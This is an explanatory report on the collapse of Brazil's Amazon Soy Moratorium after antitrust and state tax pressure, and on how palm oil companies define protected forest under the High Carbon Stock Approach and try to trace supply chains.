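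On 30 September CADE's tribunal postponed the start of the order to 1 January 2026. The majority outvoted both the agency's president and the member in charge of the case, according to CADE's minutes of the session (*Ata de Sessão de Julgamento*, 2025). Bloomberg's *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025* (2025) presented this as a victory for the traders, who could keep auditing their suppliers until the end of the year. José Levi, who voted with the majority, said the delay would give companies and government agencies time to reach an understanding.

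CADE described the vote as upholding the order. According to its statement, from January the traders would have had to stop collecting, storing and sharing competitively sensitive information about soy, particularly its price, volume and origin. The pact depended on information about origin, though it could have worked without shared prices or volumes.

An independent body could have kept the records and told each trader only whether a farm was eligible. Agrosatélite and the outside auditors already did some of this work. This would have addressed the concern about shared data but not the accusation of a boycott, because the traders would still have been agreeing to refuse the same farms.

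CADE's order never took effect. On 5 November 2025, at ABIOVE's request, Justice Flávio Dino of the Supreme Court (STF) suspended all court and administrative cases about the pact's legality, including CADE's, until the STF had ruled (STF, *ADI 7774 TPI / MT*, 2025).

### Mato Grosso's tax law

The Assembleia Legislativa do Estado de Mato Grosso's *Lei nº 12.709, de 24 de outubro de 2024* (2024), the state law at the center of the dispute, denies tax benefits and public land to companies that take part in agreements restricting the expansion of farming onto land that no specific environmental law protects. A company that breaks the rule loses its benefits immediately and has to repay any it wrongly received that year.

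Under this wording, companies may still agree to refuse soy from illegally cleared land, because the law already protects that land. They may also apply stricter standards to a shipment if the destination country's law requires them. So a trader could reject soy to comply with European Union rules, but it risked its tax benefits if it joined its rivals in rejecting the same soy because European supermarkets wanted them to. The text is less clear about a promise that one company makes on its own, since it covers agreements, treaties and "any other forms" of commitment.

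The law was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2025. Several political parties challenged it in the Supreme Court, according to Datagro, a Brazilian farm consultancy, and Dino suspended it in late December 2024. Four months later he partly reversed the suspension and allowed the ban on benefits to begin on 1 January 2026, a date meant to give companies and officials time to talk. The full court confirmed the date on 4 November 2025, the day before Dino suspended CADE's case.

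The traders had 4.7 billion reais (a little under US$1 billion) at stake, according to Machado da Costa's *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória* (2026). They could not easily avoid the law by buying elsewhere, because Mato Grosso grows most of the Amazon's soy. Valor International reported in 2026 that Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão had passed similar laws and that Pará and Goiás had bills pending.

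### Why the traders left together

ABIOVE and the participating companies withdrew in January 2026. Repórter Brasil reports that ADM, Bunge and Cargill left because they feared losing state tax benefits worth billions of reais. ABIOVE has also emphasized years of legal uncertainty.

The tax provision and the antitrust case probably both mattered, but the timing suggests that taxes were decisive. CADE's order and the tax provision were both due to start on 1 January, but Dino had suspended the order by then, so only the tax provision took effect. The antitrust case was still a threat because the Supreme Court might have let CADE resume it, and a trader that stayed in the pact would then have faced both penalties.

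An example with invented numbers shows why one departure would encourage others. Suppose each trader receives $10 million a year in state tax benefits and earns $6 million a year from European customers who insist on the moratorium. A trader that stays gives up the $10 million. A trader that is the only one to leave may lose the $6 million, because those customers can buy from a rival still in the moratorium, but even then it is $4 million better off than if it had stayed. If the other traders leave too, the customers have few alternatives, so the trader may lose hardly any of their business and gain almost the full $10 million by leaving.

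The traders had joined the pact together in 2006 so that none would lose crops to a rival, and leaving together similarly protected them from losing customers. European customers could have kept a trader in the pact only by offering it more, or threatening to take away more, than the tax benefits were worth. That would have been difficult because their share of the trade was small and shrinking.

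### The Supreme Court's ruling

Dino tried to broker a compromise in April 2026 by calling growers, soy processors and environmental groups to a conciliation hearing. The traders had left the pact three months earlier, and the case went to a decision.

On 12 August the court ruled that the pact was constitutional and that states could still deny benefits to its members. Macia (2026), in *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições*, reports that Dino, whose opinion prevailed, called this a balance. Dino reasoned that companies are free to buy soy from whomever they like, but governments do not have to design their tax incentives to suit them.

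Six of the nine justices who voted found the pact constitutional. The other three, Dias Toffoli, Luiz Fux and André Mendonça, thought CADE should decide whether it was valid (Richter, 2026, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*). The court's president, Edson Fachin, agreed with Dino about the pact but voted against the tax provisions, arguing that a state may not use taxes to penalize companies for giving the environment more protection. The court did require states to give notice, so they can withdraw benefits only from the following year or after 90 days, depending on the case.

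The court also ordered an end to the lawsuits and administrative cases against the pact. On 21 August, MLex's *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reported that CADE had closed its investigation. CADE closed it because of the court's order, so it never reached a final decision on whether the traders had formed a cartel or whether the forest they saved could have justified one.

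That leaves some legal risk for any new agreement. Bressane points out that the ruling may not protect companies from antitrust cases over future conduct, and that the losing parties can still appeal to the Supreme Court itself. Famato also regrets that the ruling stopped CADE's technical analysis.

Campaigners disagreed about how much they had won. In *Amazon Soy Moratorium Ruled Constitutional*, Mighty Earth calls on companies to act now that the court has confirmed their right to go beyond the legal minimum. Angela Barbarulo, Greenpeace Brazil's legal coordinator, was more cautious. In the Associated Press story *Court deals major blow to Amazon soy moratorium* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), she sees an apparent contradiction in recognizing the pact's importance while upholding laws that can weaken it.

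The two parts of the ruling are legally compatible, because no company has an automatic right to a tax benefit. But Barbarulo has a point about the commercial effect, because when a trader's competitors all receive the same benefit, losing it works much like a fine for joining the pact.

The companies show little sign of returning. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling and said it hoped for a new phase of dialogue, but the Associated Press judged from its wording that the ruling was unlikely to revive the pact. Mato Grosso's soy growers promised to fight any future agreement that brought back the same restrictions.

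### What could replace the pact

The soy industry prefers stricter enforcement of the Forest Code to another ban on all clearing. One model is the Green Grains Protocol, which federal prosecutors run in Pará. Rausch and colleagues explain that each company checks its own purchases against common rules and hires an auditor to examine a sample. The prosecutors' cattle settlements work in a similar way.

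The protocol has a political advantage because the state tax laws don't penalize companies for refusing illegal soy. It could also prevent a good deal of clearing if companies applied it strictly, since most of the clearing on blocked soy farms was illegal. But the experience with cattle suggests that companies may sign and then skip the audits. Owners can also eventually settle a breach of the Forest Code, and their soy may then become acceptable again. The protocol so far covers only Pará, although efforts to extend it nationwide have begun.

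Rausch and colleagues propose combining the protocol with a zero-deforestation rule. One way is for the Environment Ministry to publish a list of properties with no deforestation since 2008, which a 2023 presidential decree already authorizes it to do. If the government did the checking, traders would not have to pool information about their suppliers, and each could decide separately whether to use the list. That should make an antitrust case harder to bring, though an agreement among traders to buy only from listed farms would raise the same antitrust problem.

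The list could also close one of the moratorium's largest gaps by excluding a property for any clearing after 2008, even if the owner used the land for cattle. It could cover corn and the Cerrado as well. But it would depend on the government in power, and Rausch and colleagues warn that farm lobbies have already advanced a bill to restrict the use of satellite images in environmental enforcement.

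Foreign governments may also pressure Brazil. In June 2026 the Office of the United States Trade Representative cited Mato Grosso's law in a decision supporting a 25% tariff against Brazil. According to Rausch and colleagues, the office concluded that the states were giving Brazil an unfair trade advantage by removing companies' incentive to limit deforestation.

Supporters of the state laws had presented them partly as a defence of Brazil's sovereignty, yet one of the laws helped justify a foreign tariff. The United States competes with Brazil to sell soy and buys little from Brazil, so the tariff would fall mainly on other Brazilian exporters and give soy growers little direct reason to change their position. The decision may owe as much to American commercial interests as to concern for the forest.

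### Why the 2026 deforestation figures don't test the exit

No obvious surge in clearing has followed the traders' departure. The Jamaica Gleaner story reported in August 2026 that deforestation in the Amazon had fallen to its lowest level in a decade under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. It is too early to tell what difference the end of the pact has made.

The harvest of early 2026 came from soy planted before the traders left the moratorium. The first planting season after their exit began around September or October 2026. Farmers often wait before sowing soy on newly cleared land, so soy fields may take several years to appear on forest cleared since January.

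The government's yearly deforestation map will show new clearing sooner, but each map covers August to July, so the one for the year to July 2026 includes five months when the pact was still in force. The first map to cover a full year without the pact will be the one for the year to July 2027.

The exit's first visible effect may be more soy on land that is already cleared. Owners can now try to sell soy from land they cleared between 2008 and 2025, including the 739,000 hectares they cleared legally. If they plant soy there instead of grazing cattle, the soy area will grow without any immediate loss of forest. Forest loss would come later, through displaced ranching and speculative clearing.

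Total deforestation could also keep falling for other reasons even if the projection of 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing is right. A fair test would therefore repeat Heilmayr and colleagues' comparison and check whether clearing on soy-suitable land in the Amazon rises relative to clearing in the Cerrado and on Amazon land unsuited to soy. INPE's maps can supply the forest data, but the traders used to pay for the yearly survey of soy on newly cleared land, and someone else may now have to fund it.

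## How palm oil companies define which forest is off-limits

The Soy Moratorium could rely on a cutoff date because Brazil mapped deforestation every year, though the map generally left out regrown forest. That omission would have been much larger in Indonesia, because loggers had worked through much of the lowland forest and other land was growing back after fire or farming. A single concession, the area a government licenses a company to plant, could contain tall forest, thin logged forest, thickets of young trees and open grassland.

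With only a cutoff date, companies and campaigners would still have disagreed about which land counted as forest. Protecting only forest that nobody had logged would have let companies clear most of the trees in many concessions, while protecting every thicket would have left them little land to plant. They eventually agreed on the High Carbon Stock Approach, which sorts land into forest to protect and degraded land that companies may plant. Companies with NDPE policies use it to work out what "no deforestation" means on a particular piece of land.

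### The 35-tonne figure

Golden Agri-Resources promised in 2011 not to clear land that held more than a provisional limit of 35 tonnes of carbon per hectare, counting only the vegetation above ground. Carbon indicated how much forest was left, since a hectare with more and larger trees stores more carbon. Surveyors measure the trees in a small plot and use standard formulas to convert their diameters into dry weight, about half of which is carbon. If the trees in a 500-square-meter plot have a dry weight of 4 tonnes, a hectare of similar vegetation would weigh 80 tonnes and hold about 40 tonnes of carbon, slightly over the limit.

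The company and its subsidiary SMART worked with Greenpeace and The Forest Trust to test the idea in the field. They wanted a practical, affordable way to tell forest from degraded land (Greenpeace, 2013). Golden Agri-Resources and SMART's *Laporan Penelitian Hutan Ber-Stok Karbon Tinggi* (2012) describes how the team sorted vegetation into classes and laid out sample plots. The team found six classes with different average amounts of carbon, according to Earthworm's *High Carbon Stock Forest Study Report Published* (2012). Greenpeace said the results supported the 35-tonne limit.

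The former opponents presented *HCS Forest Study* together in Jakarta (Dharsono, Perkasa and Maitar, 2012). Daud Dharsono ran SMART, and Bustar Maitar had spoken for Greenpeace against SMART's parent group during the KitKat campaign.

The limit separated what the study called "young scrub" from "old scrub". The current names, "scrub" and "young regenerating forest", make it clearer why companies may clear only the first. Carbon alone is a poor guide to what is worth keeping, because a hectare with 40 tonnes matters more beside a large forest than alone between two roads. Decisions under the later method therefore also depend on a patch's size and surroundings.

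### From satellite image to planting plan

The HCS Approach Steering Group's *The HCS Approach Toolkit* (2015) turned the pilot study into a full procedure, and a second version followed in 2017. The steering group belongs to HCSA, the organization of companies and campaign groups that maintains the method.

The people who live on the land first help map the areas they farm and use, and they can refuse the plantation altogether. Analysts then use satellite images to divide the land into six classes: high, medium and low density forest, young regenerating forest, scrub, and cleared or open land. Field teams check the classes on the ground and measure sample plots to estimate how much carbon each class holds, as HCSA's *What is the High Carbon Stock Approach?* describes.

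The first four classes count as High Carbon Stock forest, so the most important boundary is between young regenerating forest and scrub. In young regenerating forest, the trees have begun to form a forest again, while scrub is mostly low growth with scattered trees. Telling them apart depends partly on judgment, and a company that wants to plant on the land benefits if it is classed as scrub.

Next, analysts join touching areas of forest into patches and measure each patch's core, the part at least 100 meters from the edge. Forest near an edge is more exposed to whatever happens outside it. The decision tree in the 2017 toolkit, which Xu (2019), in *High Carbon Stock Approach and Analysis to Southeast Asia Regions*, reproduces, sorts patches by the size of this core:

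- **More than 100 hectares:** The company must protect the patch.
- **10 to 100 hectares:** The company must protect the patch if it is within 200 meters of a high-priority patch (one with a core above 100 hectares). Otherwise the result depends on the risk from nearby roads, settlements, logging and similar activity. A low-risk patch stays. A high-risk patch also stays if it has more than 10 hectares of low density forest or better, but the company must act to reduce the risk. Any other high-risk patch needs a biodiversity check.
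- **Less than 10 hectares:** The 200-meter rule applies here too. If an isolated patch is in a landscape with less than 30% forest cover, it needs a biodiversity check. Where forest covers 30–80% of the landscape, the company can usually propose to develop it.

The size of a patch's core depends on the patch's shape as well as its total area. A square patch must cover 144 hectares, with sides of 1.2 kilometers, to have a core of 100 hectares. A strip of forest 200 meters wide has no core, however long it is.

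Separate checks cover peat and high conservation values, such as rare species and important ecosystems. These checks apply whatever grows on the land, so peat is off-limits even if only grass grows on it.

The company can then simplify the boundaries through what the toolkit calls "give and take". It may clear some small patches and narrow strips of forest if it restores a larger area elsewhere. Local communities have to agree to the resulting land-use plan before work begins, according to HCSA.

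### A 5,000-hectare example

This example applies the decision tree to an invented concession in a landscape that is 40% forest. Surveyors have already checked the classes on the ground, and none of the areas overlap.

| Land | Area (hectares) | Core (hectares) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch, 3 by 4 km | 1,200 | 1,064 | Protect |
| Middling patch, 900 by 1,000 m, isolated and beside a public road | 90 | 56 | Protect and reduce the risk |
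| Small patch, 400 by 400 m, 150 m from the large one | 16 | 4 | Protect |
| Three isolated patches of the same size | 48 | 4 each | May clear in exchange for restoring more elsewhere |
| Open peatland | 300 | – | Protect |
| Riverbanks and other areas of high conservation value | 150 | – | Protect |
| Village farmland | 400 | – | Leave to the villagers |
| Scrub and open land on mineral soil | 2,796 | – | May plant, with consent |

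The company can plant at most 2,796 hectares, or 56% of the concession, before any exchange. If it clears the three isolated patches, it must restore more than 48 hectares, for instance 50 hectares of scrub between the large patch and its small neighbor. It would end up with 2,794 hectares of palms, two fewer than before, but the plantation would be easier to work and the forest would be in fewer pieces.

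The 90-hectare patch comes closest to losing protection. It stays off-limits because 30 hectares are low density forest and the other 60 are young regenerating forest. If all 90 were young regenerating forest, the patch would go to a biodiversity check, and the company might be able to clear it.

### The rival study

In 2014 several signatories of the *Sustainable Palm Oil Manifesto*, including Cargill, Musim Mas, Sime Darby and Asian Agri, commissioned their own study of which forest should be off-limits. In the manifesto, the traders and processors promised to work with growers to adopt whatever carbon thresholds the study recommended. Campaign groups declined an invitation to take part. They had asked the companies to plant only on grassland and scrub until the study was finished, and the companies refused, according to Eco-Business' *Row erupts over magic number that could save forests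 from palm oil*. The refusal made it easy to suspect that the companies were using the study to delay.

The study was still serious work. In *Latest chapter in the palm oil and deforestation saga*, its co-chair, the British environmentalist Jonathon Porritt, describes 17 commissioned research papers and a separate report by independent scientists. Its method, HCS+, would have protected all forest with more than 75 tonnes of carbon per hectare and forest on peat, according to Eco-Business' *Sabah to test High Carbon Stock for sustainable oil palm*. The October 2015 draft would have let companies clear land with 25 to 75 tonnes per hectare if the development as a whole was "carbon neutral".

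Suppose the middling patch's 60 hectares of young forest hold 50 tonnes of carbon per hectare, and oil palms hold an average of 40 over their lives. Replacing the forest with palms loses 600 tonnes. Planting palms on 20 hectares of open land that holds 10 tonnes per hectare gains 600 tonnes, so the company could clear all 60 hectares of forest with no net loss of carbon.

The draft did not define a forest, as Mongabay's *Sustainable Palm Oil Manifesto group's High Carbon Stock forests study* (2015) reported, and this was the critics' main objection. The Union of Concerned Scientists compared the draft to a beautifully made square wheel in *The SPOM High Carbon Stock Study*. Greenpeace also objected that companies alone controlled the study.

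The study's leader, Raison (2015), argued that HCS+ covered much more than carbon. He said it would protect other forest values, do more for human rights and welfare, and be acceptable to governments and local communities as well as companies. At the same industry meeting, Greenpeace's Rosoman (2015) said the two sides disagreed because their methods had different goals. HCS+ aimed at emissions and sustainable development, while the other method aimed at no deforestation. That seems right, and it explains why HCS+ was a poor fit for companies that had already promised their customers no deforestation. Governments that wanted more farmland had more reason to like it, and the forestry department of Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo, offered to test it.

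With two definitions in use, a grower could follow the looser one and still say it had a no-deforestation policy, and a trader whose customers used different definitions would have had to explain the difference. Wilmar took part in both efforts and says in Greenpeace's *HCS Convergence Process Concludes* that it wanted to bring them together.

After a year of talks, the two sides announced a single method in November 2016. IOI Group's *Agreement on Unified Approach to Implementing No Deforestation Commitments* (2016) lists the points they agreed on, including the role of carbon, community consent and how to treat young regenerating forest in fragmented landscapes. The campaigners' approach largely prevailed. The 2017 decision tree sorts land by vegetation class and patch size and has no carbon threshold. HCSA also adopted 14 social requirements that year, which addressed some of the concerns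 about local people that HCS+ had emphasized.

In November 2018 the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) wrote the method into its certification standard. Members must have land assessed before any new clearing after 15 November 2018, even on plantations that are not yet certified. Palm oil needed a cutoff date, as soy did, because a company could otherwise clear a patch first and then have it surveyed as open land.

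### Where the method fits badly

The negotiators designed the unified method for fragmented landscapes in moist tropical forest, according to the HCS Convergence Working Group's *HCS Convergence Agreement* (2016). The method is much harder to apply where forest covers nearly all the land. If a single patch took up 90% of the 5,000-hectare concession, the company could plant at most 500 hectares. People in such places can fairly complain that the rule restricts them most because they have cleared the least forest.

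The reply is that these are some of the last large tropical forests, where a plantation would do the most damage. That is a good answer to a company, which can plant elsewhere, but a weaker one to a village that can't move. Rosoman, as co-chair of HCSA's steering group, conceded in a presentation that the method was not yet working well in such regions or for smallholders. In November 2018 RSPO and HCSA agreed to set up a joint group to work out rules for places with high forest cover.

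The main problem for smallholders is cost. A family with a few hectares of palms can't pay for satellite analysis, sample plots and a biodiversity survey. HCSA spent years testing a simpler version of this assessment with Indonesian farmers and launched it in June 2024, partly to help smallholders sell to markets that require deforestation-free goods.

Many forest villages practice swidden farming, in which people clear a plot, grow food for a few seasons and then leave it to regrow. An old fallow can look just like young regenerating forest in a satellite image, so an assessor who relied on the image might put a family's future field into a conservation area. Mapping village land first should prevent this, but only if the villagers are properly consulted. HCSA has also issued separate advice on swidden areas.

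When the two sides announced the 2016 agreement, Marcus Colchester of the human rights group Forest Peoples Programme said the next task was to create independent checks and a means of redress, according to the group's *Agreement reached on unified High Carbon Stocks method* (2016). Local groups are still asking for something similar. Palm Oil Magazine's *Duta Sampit Pushes for Transparency and Fair Implementation* (2025) covers a final consultation in Central Kalimantan that October, on an assessment for the company PT Unggul Lestari.

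Villagers can withhold consent for a company's plantation, but if they clear their own forest for oil palm, buyers with NDPE policies may refuse the fruit. For existing plantations, HCSA requires companies to negotiate with local people before changes in land use affect them, though it was still piloting this requirement in 2024.

### Companies leave the organization

Several of the method's most important backers have left HCSA. Wilmar resigned in 2020 after six years, complaining of poor governance, but said it would keep using the method, according to Eco-Business' *Palm oil giant Wilmar quits High Carbon Stock Approach citing governance issues*. Wilmar had briefly co-chaired HCSA with Greenpeace, until Greenpeace objected to Wilmar's influence.

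Golden Agri-Resources, which had helped invent the method, later let its HCSA membership lapse. The company cited a growing overlap with other bodies such as RSPO, according to a Mongabay article reposted by APSN (2024). In Eco-Business' *Two more palm oil giants quit no-deforestation initiative HCSA*, Rosoman questioned whether the company was serious about its promises. The bodies did overlap, because RSPO had required these assessments from its members since 2018. But by leaving, the company stopped helping to maintain a method its own policy depended on. The Indonesian smallholders' union SPKS also resigned.

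In May 2026 HCSA handed the smallholder toolkit to an Indonesian foundation, Farmers for Forest Protection. HCSA is also preparing to end its work as a membership body (HCSA, 2026). Companies can keep using the published toolkit, but someone will have to update it and settle disputes, such as whether a stand of trees is scrub or young forest.

RSPO is the most likely successor, although its standard binds only its members. In 2026 RSPO was looking for consultants to field-test a draft method for assessing a whole jurisdiction at once. If the method works, a smallholder could look up a farm on a shared map instead of commissioning a survey.

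## Why palm oil is hard to trace to the plantation

A definition of protected forest doesn't help a buyer much if the buyer doesn't know where its palm oil came from. Soy traders could refuse a farm by name when they bought directly from the farmer. Palm oil traders buy oil from mills, and the mills buy much of their fruit from dealers, who mix loads from many growers. The largest traders now report that they can trace 90% or more of their oil to plantations. Yet in September 2026 campaigners found that mills supplying international traders were still taking fruit from a grower on many companies' "no buy" lists.

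### From a family's palms to a refinery tank

Palm fruit spoils quickly, so growers can't store it while they look for another buyer. Chandra and colleagues found that 77% of the growers they surveyed in Sumatra had no delivery contract with a mill and relied on intermediaries, mostly dealers. Dealers accept small loads and lend growers money. Some rent their delivery contracts to other dealers, so the person named on a mill's contract may never have handled the fruit. In the survey, 42% of growers didn't know which mill their fruit went to.

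An example with invented numbers shows how quickly one farm's fruit gets mixed with other growers' fruit. A family cuts a tonne of fruit. A dealer loads it onto a truck with a tonne from each of seven neighbors and drives to a mill, which presses 500 tonnes that day and gets about 100 tonnes of oil. The oil goes into a refinery tank with 100 tonnes from each of 19 other mills. Of the 2,000 tonnes of oil now in the tank, 0.2 tonnes came from the family's fruit. If every grower delivered one tonne of fruit, the tank holds oil from 10,000 growers.

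The refinery can name the 20 mills, and each mill can name its dealers, but perhaps only the dealer can name the eight families. If one family grew its fruit on newly cleared land, nobody can separate its oil from the rest. Tracing oil to the plantation therefore means knowing which plantations could have supplied it, not which one a particular liter came from. RSPO's stricter Identity Preserved scheme keeps certified oil separate from all other oil.

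Traders also buy from other companies' mills and refineries. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues estimated that the largest exporters of Indonesian palm oil bought between 15% and 90% of their supply through intermediaries. Some of these purchases are spot trades, one-off deals that fill a shortfall or take advantage of a low price. In a spot trade, the buyer often gets the list of supplying mills only after the purchase.

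### What the traders report

To trace palm oil to the mill, a trader needs every company along the way to pass on a list of the mills its oil came from. Tracing it to the plantation also requires each mill to identify where its fruit was grown. Goodhope, a palm oil grower, asks for each plantation's or smallholder's name, GPS coordinates, planted area and the volume supplied to the mill.

The newest company figures come from Wilmar's *Sustainability Report 2025* (2026), Apical's *Sustainability Report 2025*, Bunge's *Palm dashboard Full Year 2025* (2026) and, for Golden Agri-Resources (GAR), OFI Magazine's *Golden Agri-Resources reports close to 100% traceability to plantation*.

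| Trader, 2025 | Traceable to the mill | Traceable to the plantation |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmar | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Bunge (palm oil only) | 97% | 96% |
| Apical | 100% | 99.98% (crude palm oil) |
| Golden Agri-Resources | – | 99.8% (Indonesia) |

Wilmar's percentages are shares of volume, and the share it couldn't trace to plantations in 2023 came to about 2.6 million tonnes. Wilmar says in its *Palm NDPE Implementation Annual Report 2023* that it applies different criteria to each type of supplier, because maps and land titles are often inaccurate and information from smallholders and dealers is hard to collect. Wilmar therefore may not have a map of every plot behind the 90% it counts as traceable, but the European Union's new rules require the location of each plot.

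Control Union, a certification company, checked Wilmar's figures and gave them "limited assurance". This is the lighter of the two standard levels, in which the auditor looks for signs of error but tests the figures less thoroughly. Outsiders can't easily repeat the check, because Wilmar doesn't publish plantation data for the outside mills that supply it. Other companies supply 90% of the oil in Wilmar's refineries. Bunge relies on outside suppliers even more, buying directly from only 46 of its 1,582 mills.

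Progress at Wilmar also seems to have stalled. In 2023 the company aimed for 100% traceability to mills by 2024 and to plantations by 2025, but both traceability rates were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023. Wilmar still described them as in line with its 2025 targets, so it may have lowered the targets.

The traders' figures are hard to reconcile with a survey in which two in five growers couldn't name their mill. Both could be accurate, because a mill may have records of growers who have never heard of it, and the survey covered only Sumatra and asked about sales several years ago. But a trader can have complete records and still be wrong about where the fruit came from. WWF's *Deforestation and Conversion free palm oil traders’ assessment* (2025), which covered 13 traders, concluded that supply chains need to be more transparent before buyers can judge whether a trader's oil is free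 of deforestation.

### From a satellite alert to a suspension

Lyons-White and Knight (2018), in *Palm oil supply chain complexity impedes implementation of corporate no-deforestation commitments*, identified complexity as a major barrier to keeping company pledges, along with disagreement over what counts as deforestation, weak government support, and buyers in China and India who didn't ask about forests. They thought campaigns against individual companies were unlikely to end deforestation on their own. The High Carbon Stock Approach has since settled much of the disagreement over definitions, and traders have tried several tools to manage the complexity.

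Published mill lists let campaigners look for clearing near a trader's suppliers. Wilmar has published its full list since 2015. But the lists change slowly. Wilmar once explained that some suspended mills were still on its Rotterdam refinery's list because each quarterly update covered a whole year of purchases.

A mill list doesn't show where the fruit grew, so companies often assume it came from within 50 km of the mill. A circle with that radius covers about 7,900 square kilometers. If fruit can travel 150 km, the area is nine times as large and includes many more plantations that could be suppliers.

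Satellite companies watch these areas for new clearing. In 2023, Wilmar's system covered more than 23.4 million hectares and 1,136 supplier groups, and matched each alert to a concession and its owner. Wilmar and nine other companies also paid for a public system that detects clearing by radar, which works through cloud. Clearing is harder to link to an owner when it happens outside a mapped concession, as it often does on smallholdings.

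An alert or a campaigner's report can open a grievance, a case that the trader investigates and lists publicly. Wilmar had logged 89 grievances by December 2025 and closed 86. But closed cases aren't always resolved. Louis Dreyfus Company's *Published Grievance Master* (2025) lists one case as closed with a forest assessment still to take place once the Covid-19 situation improves.

If Wilmar confirms deforestation or new planting on peat, it suspends the supplier's whole corporate group at once. This "suspend first" rule, in force since 2019, is much stricter than the 2013 policy. To return, a group must promise to make up for any forbidden clearing since the end of 2015. By 2023 Wilmar had suspended 34 groups, which together had 2.6 million hectares of oil palm, and readmitted 21.

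TH Plantations, a Malaysian grower, was one of those that returned. In 2020 researchers accused Deru Semangat of deforestation. TH Plantations owned no shares in that company, but the two had the same parent. TH Plantations agreed to adopt a no-deforestation policy and met Wilmar's conditions by July 2021. In 2022 it signed an agreement to help conserve about 20,000 hectares of coastal forest and peatland in Johor, including by restoring a degraded area.

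Traders summarize this with the NDPE Implementation Reporting Framework, which sorts their oil by how far suppliers have got in carrying out the policy, from "unknown" to "delivering". Bunge's *Palm Oil dashboard Q4 2024* (2024) treats "delivering" oil as deforestation-free. At Wilmar's refineries in producing countries, the "delivering" share rose from 45.4% in 2022 to 91.4% in 2023. Wilmar credited better data collection, so most of the increase probably reflects better records rather than a sudden change in what growers did.

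### The First Borneo case

First Borneo is an Indonesian grower with several concessions in West Kalimantan but no mill there, so it has to sell its fruit to other companies' mills. In July 2022 Mighty Earth reported deforestation on First Borneo's land, and most of the traders and brands it contacted distanced themselves from the grower. First Borneo kept clearing forest, and satellite images showed more than 3,600 hectares of deforestation in three of its concessions between March 2023 and March 2025.

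Mighty Earth's *First Borneo* reports that in April 2025 its investigators obtained evidence that two of the concessions were selling to a mill more than 350 km away by road. GAR contacted the mill, which agreed to stop. GAR also warned other suppliers in the area not to send it First Borneo's products. By November the investigators had found two more mills buying the fruit, each nearly 300 km away. One agreed to stop buying from the concession involved. The other denied buying from First Borneo and didn't respond when shown the evidence.

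First Borneo also has a plantation in Riau, Sumatra, where Apical, a large trader, investigated a mill in its supply chain. The mill had told its suppliers not to bring fruit from First Borneo. According to Mighty Earth's *How far will First Borneo go?* (2026), Apical found that the fruit was getting in under another supplier's delivery letter, on a truck that had switched number plates before reaching the gate. The mill's records would presumably have listed the wrong plantation as the source of this fruit.

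In September 2026 Mighty Earth reported that two more mills in West Kalimantan were buying from First Borneo, one of them nearly 450 km by road from the concession. The owner of that mill promised to stop. The other mill's owner had not agreed to stop, and First Borneo was still clearing forest.

Much of Mighty Earth's evidence is confidential, but Apical's investigation and the mills' promises to stop support the main finding. GAR responded to the earlier cases by extending the area it checks to 150 km around a mill. Mighty Earth now recommends 500 km, a circle larger than Borneo. At that distance, a map of nearby plantations does little to show which ones supplied the mill, so traders need reliable records of each delivery.

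### Hidden owners

Suspending a whole group works only if the trader knows which companies belong to it. TH Plantations' link to Deru Semangat was fairly easy to establish, but other growers may have hidden such links.

First Resources, a Singapore-listed company owned by Indonesia's Fangiono family, promised to stop clearing forest in 2015. The Gecko Project's *Corporate Secrecy* presents evidence that the company secretly controlled a network of "shadow companies" that went on clearing forest in Borneo under someone else's name. After the findings, eight international brands said they would stop using First Resources' palm oil, according to ICIJ's *Deforestation Inc*. The company rejected the allegations in 2024.

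Rainforest Action Network's *Hidden Origins* (2026) adds shipping records, internal accounts and employees' testimony. Its main finding, as Hicks (2026) reports in *Investigations into Singapore palm oil firm find family ties to Borneo deforesters*, is that oil from mills run by First Resources, FAP Agri and the KAS Group was mixed at a First Resources terminal on the Mahakam River and then shipped to refineries. A trader that refused to buy from KAS could still receive its oil through First Resources.

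First Resources continues to deny common ownership and points out that the RSPO dismissed a complaint against it. Rainforest Action Network argues that the RSPO's process failed and wants buyers to investigate for themselves. Sharing a terminal doesn't prove common ownership, since competitors sometimes use the same port. But even if the companies are separate, the mixing matters to any buyer that has promised to avoid oil from KAS.

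### Uncommitted buyers and late joiners

Other fruit gets in without deception. A mill that sells to a trader with no forest policy has little reason to turn fruit away, and that trader may resell the oil to one that has a policy. Chandra and colleagues found that over 90% of growers who sold to mills with weak commitments were indirectly supplying buyers whose commitments were strong. SEI's *Two-thirds of palm oil deforestation in Indonesia linked to domestic demand* (2026) connects most of the clearing to Indonesia's own market, where foreign brands have little influence.

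A grower can also clear forest first and join later. Oil palms take about three years to bear fruit, so a new company with only young palms has nothing to sell and loses nothing if traders suspend it. When the palms mature, it can adopt a no-deforestation policy, agree to a recovery plan and ask to supply committed traders. Under Wilmar's rules, this is profitable if the recovery plan costs less than the new plantation earns. The Soy Moratorium didn't allow this because its bar was permanent.

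### The argument over suspension

The best evidence that suspension matters to growers is that 21 groups accepted Wilmar's conditions to return to its supply chain. First Borneo's long truck journeys also suggest that suspension costs it money, as in the earlier example of the ten silos, but the extra cost did not stop it from clearing land.

Critics argue that suspending growers sends them to less careful buyers and ends whatever influence the trader had over them. Thirteen of the groups Wilmar suspended, with 1.4 million hectares of oil palm, were still outside its supply chain at the end of 2023, and they are probably selling their fruit to other buyers. Wilmar accepts part of this argument for human rights cases. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Wilmar International CHRB scorecard 2022* (2022) quotes Wilmar's protocol as acknowledging that withdrawing as a buyer "could put vulnerable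 groups at risk".

The case against suspension is strongest for smallholders, because a rule can't deter people who have never heard of it. None of the independent growers in Chandra and colleagues' survey knew of the traders' rules on forest and peat, and only 4 of the 38 intermediaries interviewed knew any part of them. Most training covered practical matters such as pruning and spraying.

So far, few smallholders have lost their buyers, although a handful of mills, most of them in the Identity Preserved scheme, offered villagers prices so low that selling to them wasn't worthwhile. More smallholders could lose their buyers if traders enforced their policies strictly, because a mill can avoid the cost of checking hundreds of small plots by refusing to buy from smallholders.

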